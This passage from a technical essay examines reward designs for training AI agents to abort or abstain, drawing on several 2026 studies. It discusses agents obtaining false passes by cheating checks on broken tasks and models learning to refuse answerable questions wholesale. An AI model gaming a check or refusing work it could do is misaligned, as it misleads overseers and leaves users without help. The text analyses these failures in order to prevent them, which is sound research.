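False passes do more damage if the trainer uses forced attempts to update the agent, because the update reinforces them like real passes. Forcing would then teach the agent to cheat on the tasks where it had been right to stop. A trainer should check the passing runs before updating on them.

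Forcing might also discourage honest reports. An agent that correctly reports a broken task but is forced to attempt it earns 0 if it stays honest. With a forcing share of 2% and an abort reward of 0.2, this lowers the average reward for an honest abort on a broken task only from 0.2 to 0.196. But during the forced run, the agent has a strong incentive to cheat, because a false pass earns 1. If the trainer gave 0.2 for a failed forced attempt, a false pass would still earn 0.8 more. Giving 0.2 whatever the result would remove the incentive to cheat, but also any reason to try.

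If the trainer needs the results only for measurement, the update can treat the run as an ordinary abort with a reward of 0.2 and leave out everything the agent did after the block. Being overruled then has no effect on what the agent learns, so it can't make the agent's later reports less honest. This protection is lost if the trainer wants the agent to learn from forced attempts. Neither the lending experiments nor Che and colleagues' forced answers can show how such training would affect an agent's honesty.

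## Rewards and training designs that keep the feedback

Forced attempts recover results on tasks that the agent has already learned to abort. A trainer can also design training so that fewer results go missing. The trainer can withhold the abort option until the model is in use, adjust the abort reward to the model's measured ability, or include tasks known to be unsolvable in the training set. Each design recovers a different part of the missing information.

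### Attempting everything and reporting confidence

The most direct design has no abort option during training. The model attempts every task and reports its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1, that the attempt will pass. Only once the model is in use does a separate rule compare c with the abort reward and withhold the attempt if c is lower. Che and colleagues propose this as a repair for the collapse they found. They score each answer as

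αY + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on correctness. The squared difference is called the Brier score, and lower values are better. If the model succeeds with probability p, the slope of the average score with respect to c is 2(p − c), so training pushes the reported confidence toward the true success rate from either side. This slope doesn't contain the factor σ'(v) that vanishes when a model almost always aborts.

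The weight α has to be greater than 1, because otherwise a model can score higher by succeeding less often. The table shows the average score, αp + 1 − p + p², of a model that accurately reports its success rate p.

| Success rate | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.96 |

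With α = 0, a model that always fails and reports zero confidence gets a perfect score, while one that succeeds 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence gets 0.79. Training would therefore teach the model to fail reliably on hard tasks. At α = 1, the score rises with the success rate p, but its slope is zero at p = 0, so a model that never succeeds gets no training signal to improve. Any α above 1 makes the slope positive there.

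A flat region in the confidence score is similarly harmful. When Che and colleagues made the score constant for all confidence levels below the abort threshold, the learned confidence moved to the threshold, and the model never performed better in use than it did with the full score.

In simulations with a threshold of 0.82, models trained with the full score answered nearly as many questions as the best possible policy. With a strong confidence signal, they answered 44.2% of questions, compared with 46.9% for the best policy. With a weak signal, they answered 3.4%, compared with 3.5%. Models trained with an abstain action answered no questions in either case.

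Che and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with α = 2 on the same mixture of questions that had made it stop answering. Coverage, the share of high-accuracy questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold, rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81 in three runs. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a coverage of 0.98, an accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05.

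These results show that the design prevents collapse, but they are weaker evidence that the models learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. A model that is right 69% of the time and reports 69% confidence on every question has a Brier score of 0.21. If the smaller model's accuracy and Brier score were measured on the same questions, most of the improvement in the score could come from its higher accuracy. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a linear classifier and didn't test whether a model could state its confidence in words.

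Mandatory attempts give the trainer a result for every task, so success rates no longer depend on what the agent chose to do. However, the trainer has to complete every run, which would add about 45% to the computing steps in the earlier example of 10,000 aborted tasks. Broken tasks also remain a problem. The confidence report estimates the chance of passing the check by any means, so if an agent gets a false pass on a broken task half the time, an accurate report is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.2 would let it go ahead. During training, the agent could only cheat or fail on such tasks.

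### Abstaining without abstention training

Training can also leave out the confidence report. In October 2026, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* tested a method called TAPS. TAPS first trains a model only to answer correctly, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. It then fits a separate confidence estimator to the trained model and withholds answers whose estimated confidence is below an adjustable threshold.

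The researchers compared TAPS with three methods that train models to abstain, using three language models and three sets of factual questions. Because a model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions, they set the threshold so that TAPS answered the same share as each method it was compared with. TAPS with a classifier on the model's internal state had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, 8.1 below that of a fine-tuning method called R-Tuning, and 9.4 below that of UCPO, another reinforcement learning method. It beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average advantage came entirely from one reasoning model, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS did slightly worse than TruthRL on average.

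TruthRL's abstention training seems to have helped mainly by improving the answers. The starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. A simple threshold did equally well at choosing what to decline. It declined questions on which the starting model's sampled answers disagreed too much in meaning, and the starting model was wrong on 84.6% of them. TruthRL had a lower error rate than the threshold because it answered more questions correctly, which ordinary accuracy training can also achieve.

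TAPS also lets the trainer choose the threshold after training, so one model can serve at any answer rate. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with equivalent abort rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 changed its answer rate by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. But the TAPS estimator has to be refitted as the model changes. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in a Llama model, and the classifier stayed reliable because the researchers refitted it to the trained model. Refitting requires fresh attempts with known results, which are available only if the model still attempts everything. The study didn't test agents.

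Letting an agent finish before a rule decides whether to withhold its work would waste a lot of computing time. Davidov and colleagues instead apply the threshold during the run, using a small network that predicts the final result from the model's internal state at every point. They train this network on finished solutions from a model without an abort option.

On olympiad mathematics, a Phi-3 model solved 16% of all problems. When the rule stopped 90% of its runs, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that made the stopping decision before the run or at a fixed point. A network trained on grade-school problems did almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems, so the trainer may not need completed runs for every kind of task.

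The network predicts whether a run will succeed if it continues to the end, so it ignores the value of being able to stop later. In the earlier example, where a first look at the code reveals either a workable approach or a dead end, an agent using a simple threshold would abort at once, although looking first earns more on average. Making this mistake when the network is in use doesn't damage training, because the completed runs include both successes and failures.

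### Setting the abort reward from measured success

A trainer who wants the model itself to learn when to stop can keep the abort action and vary its reward from task to task. Zhang and colleagues designed such a method, AWA-RL, for the search agents whose runs collapsed under small fixed rewards. They first measure the success rate p₀ on every training question, using a version of the model that cannot abstain. The basic reward for refusing a question is

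1 − max(p₀, 0.05)^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. A lower γ makes refusing less rewarding, especially on hard questions.

| Measured success rate | Refusal reward, γ = 1 | Refusal reward, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

As long as the measured success rates are accurate, answering is worthwhile above a rate of 50% with γ = 1, 38% with γ = 0.5 and about 24.5% with γ = 0.2. Refusing earns the agent a lot on a hard question and almost nothing on an easy one, but the policy can still learn to refuse both if it can't tell them apart.

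A second component reacts to the overall refusal rate. The measured rates imply a forecast μ, which is 1 minus the batch average of max(p₀, 0.05)^γ. If the agent refuses a larger share ρ of the batch, the basic reward R falls by

(R + 1)(ρ − μ)/(1 − μ).

Suppose the forecast refusal rate is 30% and refusing a question has a basic reward of 0.4. If the agent refuses 65% of the batch, refusing this question earns −0.3. If it refuses everything, each refusal earns −1. The reward rises when the agent refuses less often than forecast, so at a refusal rate of 15%, refusing the same question earns 0.7. Zhang and colleagues smooth these changes so that chance variation between batches doesn't constantly move the reward.

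The penalty has to act before attempts disappear, because a group made up entirely of refusals produces no gradient, whatever each refusal earns.

The method avoided complete collapse in both versions of the agent at every setting tested.

| Model | Refusal reward | Refused | Correct | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 1.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| Original | AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 36.0% | 32.2% | 47.5% |
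| Original | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 24.6% | 45.9% | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuned | none | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Fine-tuned | fixed at 0.20 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Fine-tuned | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

The fine-tuned agent refused 18 percentage points more questions when trained using AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 than when trained without a refusal reward, and it got 2.3 points fewer right. If the agent trained without that reward is a fair guide, the AWA-RL agent would have answered about 13% of the extra refused questions correctly, compared with 28% for the agent trained with a fixed reward of 0.20. By this estimate, the AWA-RL agent chose better which questions to refuse. However, the original model did poorly with γ = 1. It refused more than a third of the questions, and its remaining answers were less accurate than without any refusal reward.

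The measured rates supply an outcome for every question before abstention begins, but they describe an older model. Suppose the agent solved a question 5% of the time when the rates were measured, so refusing it earns a reward of 0.45 with γ = 0.2. If practice on other questions raises its chance to 40%, refusing still earns a higher reward than answering because the reward is based on the old rate. If the rate were measured again, refusing would earn only 0.17, and the agent should answer. An agent that keeps refusing the question never produces the successes that would reveal the change.

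The batch adjustment can make this worse. As the agent improves, it should refuse less often than the old forecast. AWA-RL then raises the refusal rewards as if the agent were answering too readily, which pushes it back toward the refusal rate that suited its earlier ability. This probably mattered little in the fine-tuned runs, because reinforcement learning without a refusal reward raised accuracy only from 53% to 55%. A longer run in which the agent learns new skills would need regular measurements with the abort option disabled.

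### Estimates from the current runs

*KARL* (2026) makes the same criticism of rates measured in advance and instead estimates the model's ability from its current responses. *TIAR* (2026) uses the success rate p̂ among the attempts in the current group. Its target reward for abstaining is 1 − 2p̂ when a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, which is equivalent to an abort reward of 1 − p̂ on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals AWA-RL's basic reward with γ = 1, except that the rate is up to date.

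Fresh estimates depend on the attempts that the abort option removes. If only one of eight runs is an attempt, p̂ is 0 or 1, and if none is, p̂ is undefined. p̂ can also be too high when the agent continues only on promising paths.

*REIN* (2026) counts missing attempts as evidence for aborting. It samples 16 responses to a question and classifies the question as within the model's ability if at least one is correct. Abstaining earns −1 on those questions and +1 on the rest. Suppose the model would answer a question correctly half the time but abstains in 14 of the 16 runs. Both remaining attempts fail 25% of the time, and each of the 14 abstentions then earns +1. If all 16 runs abstain, REIN always classifies the question as beyond the model's ability. REIN describes its estimate as relative to the current policy and not as a true label of what the model knows, but it assigns rewards as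 if the estimate were a true label.

This kind of estimate is safest while the model still attempts most tasks, which is one reason to introduce the abort reward late. KARL starts with an exploration stage and calibrates abstention in a later one. *BAPO* (2026) gives search agents no reward for "I don't know" until their performance levels off. It also withholds the reward on questions where the agent's answers still vary widely, which it treats as a sign that the agent is exploring.

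### Generous, then cut

*Honesty Is a Race* uses a numerical test in place of the judgment that performance has leveled off. Training starts with a success reward that is generous compared with the abort reward, so that p/a is above 1. The trainer switches to the intended, less generous setting only when the model's success rate is high enough to keep p/a above 1 there. If success always earns 1, this means starting with a low abort reward and raising it.

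Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on their logic task, where claiming without proof that a goal follows is the equivalent of aborting. With proofs two levels deep, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0 and then cut it to 0.95, both calculated from the starting success rate of 0.77. This corresponds to raising the abort reward from about 0.26 to about 0.81. By then the success rate had risen to 0.87, so the model's actual ratio after the cut was 1.06. It kept attempting 89% to 99% of the relevant test problems for another 100 steps. Models trained at 0.95 from the start had dropped to attempting between 6% and 48% before recovering.

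A control run tested the effect of checked practice by rewarding attempts at random during the generous phase, without checking them. The success rate stayed at 0.76. After the same cut, the model's attempt rate fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. It recovered even though the ratio was only 0.93 at the cut, which suggests that the numerical test is conservative. Each of these two schedules had only one run.

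With proofs three levels deep, the model's starting success rate was 0.66. The researchers trained it for 200 steps with a reward only for valid proofs and lists, and its success rate rose to 0.77. They then added an abort reward of about 0.72. The improved model's success rate was 1.07 times this reward, while the original's would have been 0.92 times. Three runs from the improved model attempted at least 67% of the problems throughout the next 160 steps and ended at 78% to 82%. Three runs from the original model, with the same abort reward from the start, ended at 20% to 47%.

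The early phase gives the trainer many results while the agent can still learn from them, and the switch depends on a success rate that the trainer can measure. After the switch, new aborts hide results as before. The schedule also does not account for broken tasks. If a low abort reward encourages cheating, false passes in the early phase will raise the measured success rate and could trigger the switch before the agent has learned enough.

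If the abort reward depends on a running success rate, that rate has to cover aborted tasks too. According to *Honesty Is a Race*, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* tests a schedule that keeps the reward for a safe fallback at a fixed multiple of the running success rate. Suppose a trainer uses a multiple of 0.8 for the agent that passes 80% of its attempts but would pass only 62% of all tasks. If the running rate counts only attempts, the abort reward becomes 0.64. Aborting every task would then earn more than attempting every task, which would earn 0.62 on average, although the trainer had meant to keep the abort reward safely below the success rate.

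### Tasks that the trainer knows to be unsolvable

So far the trainer has judged aborts by estimating how often the model would succeed, but it doesn't need an estimate for tasks it has deliberately made unsolvable, because aborting them is correct. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions, about 30% of which lacked a necessary fact or were otherwise unanswerable. On the unanswerable questions, the model earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing, which a separate language model checked by comparing the explanation with a reference. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1.

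On the study's own test, the trained model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of cases. It answered 57.2% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 48.8%, but wrongly declined 20.4% of them.

A version trained without unanswerable questions answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly and declined only 0.5%, though it also declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. If that version is a fair guide, the full model could have correctly answered about half of the extra answerable questions it declined. The penalty for wrongly declining still helped, because without it the model declined 36.2% of the answerable questions.

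The model declines some answerable questions despite the penalty because it is uncertain which questions are answerable. Suppose it has a 50% chance of solving a question that is answerable and can fully explain the fault in one that isn't. Declining then has the higher expected reward whenever the model assigns more than a 60% probability to the question being unanswerable.

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of unanswerable questions in their mixed runs, which did not penalize wrong refusals. As the share grew, the original model refused far more ordinary questions, while the fine-tuned model's refusal rate on them hardly changed.

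| Unanswerable share of training | Original model: refused | Original model: correct | Fine-tuned model: refused | Fine-tuned model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

Varying the share of refusals in the fine-tuning examples had little effect on the refusal rate. Shares of 10%, 20% and 30% led to refusal rates of 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7%, respectively. A trainer therefore can't expect to get a particular amount of aborting by choosing the share of unsolvable tasks in advance.

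Planted tasks show whether the agent recognizes the faults that the trainer knows how to create. Natural tasks may be broken in other ways, and the agent may abort many of them only because they are hard. Liang and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning on refusals varied widely even between question collections. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose by 58.7 percentage points on their own test, most of which came from the same sources as the fine-tuning data, but by only 10.1 and 9.1 points on two collections that the model had never seen in training. Before fine-tuning, the model declined 82.3% of the unanswerable questions in one of those two collections, which left little room for improvement, but only 30.0% in the other.

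Even if planted and natural faults were identical, most aborts would remain unexplained. Suppose an agent aborts 95 of 100 planted tasks and 300 of 1,000 ordinary ones, and the trainer knows that 100 of the ordinary tasks are broken. If the agent aborts those at the same rate as planted tasks, about 95 of the 300 aborts are justified and the other 205 are on sound tasks. The planted tasks don't show whether the agent would have passed 5 of those 205 or 200, because their labels are evidence about solvability, while the decision to abort a sound task depends on p.

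### Filling the gap with predictions

A trainer could instead predict how an aborted run would have ended. The nearest tested method saves time by stopping every run early. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent on runs stopped after 40 turns. A language model scored each unfinished run against task-specific criteria, such as whether the agent had found the relevant code or tested its changes. This score replaced the software test results in the training update.

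The researchers derived the criteria from earlier runs on each training task, and they had test results for every run. A stronger model compared successful and unsuccessful runs, wrote criteria that separated them, and kept a revision only if it predicted the test results better. Adjusting the weights of the criteria then raised how often they picked the passing run in held-out pairs, from 66.4% to 72.9%.

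The trained agent solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% for an agent trained on full runs with test results and 44.5% before training. Its training used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the earlier runs or the work of writing the criteria. The 1.9-point lead is small, and the published uncertainty leaves out variation between training runs. Still, the predictions worked about as well for training as real results did, partly because they distinguished runs that the tests scored alike. In full-run training, 34.3% of groups had identical test results, while only 9.9% of groups had no usable difference in the scoring model's predictions.

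During training, the scores agreed with the test results on 60.9% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yao and colleagues suggest several reasons, including errors by the scoring model and changes in the agent's behavior since the earlier runs. A trainer would therefore have to collect new completed runs from time to time to keep the predictions accurate.

Aborts make such data harder to get. If the agent stops at apparent dead ends, no completed run shows what would have followed, and a predictor has to extrapolate from more promising paths. If the agent always aborts a task, there are no successful and unsuccessful runs to compare, so this method couldn't produce criteria for that task. Davidov and colleagues avoided this problem by training their predictor on a model that couldn't abort.

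To update the agent, Yao and colleagues also need the scores only to rank runs on the same task, so a score of 0.6 doesn't have to mean a 60% chance of passing. But an agent deciding whether to abort has to compare its chance of passing with the abort reward. If the four runs in a group have true chances of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, a scoring model can rank them perfectly without showing that, with an abort reward of 0.2, the agent should have stopped all four.
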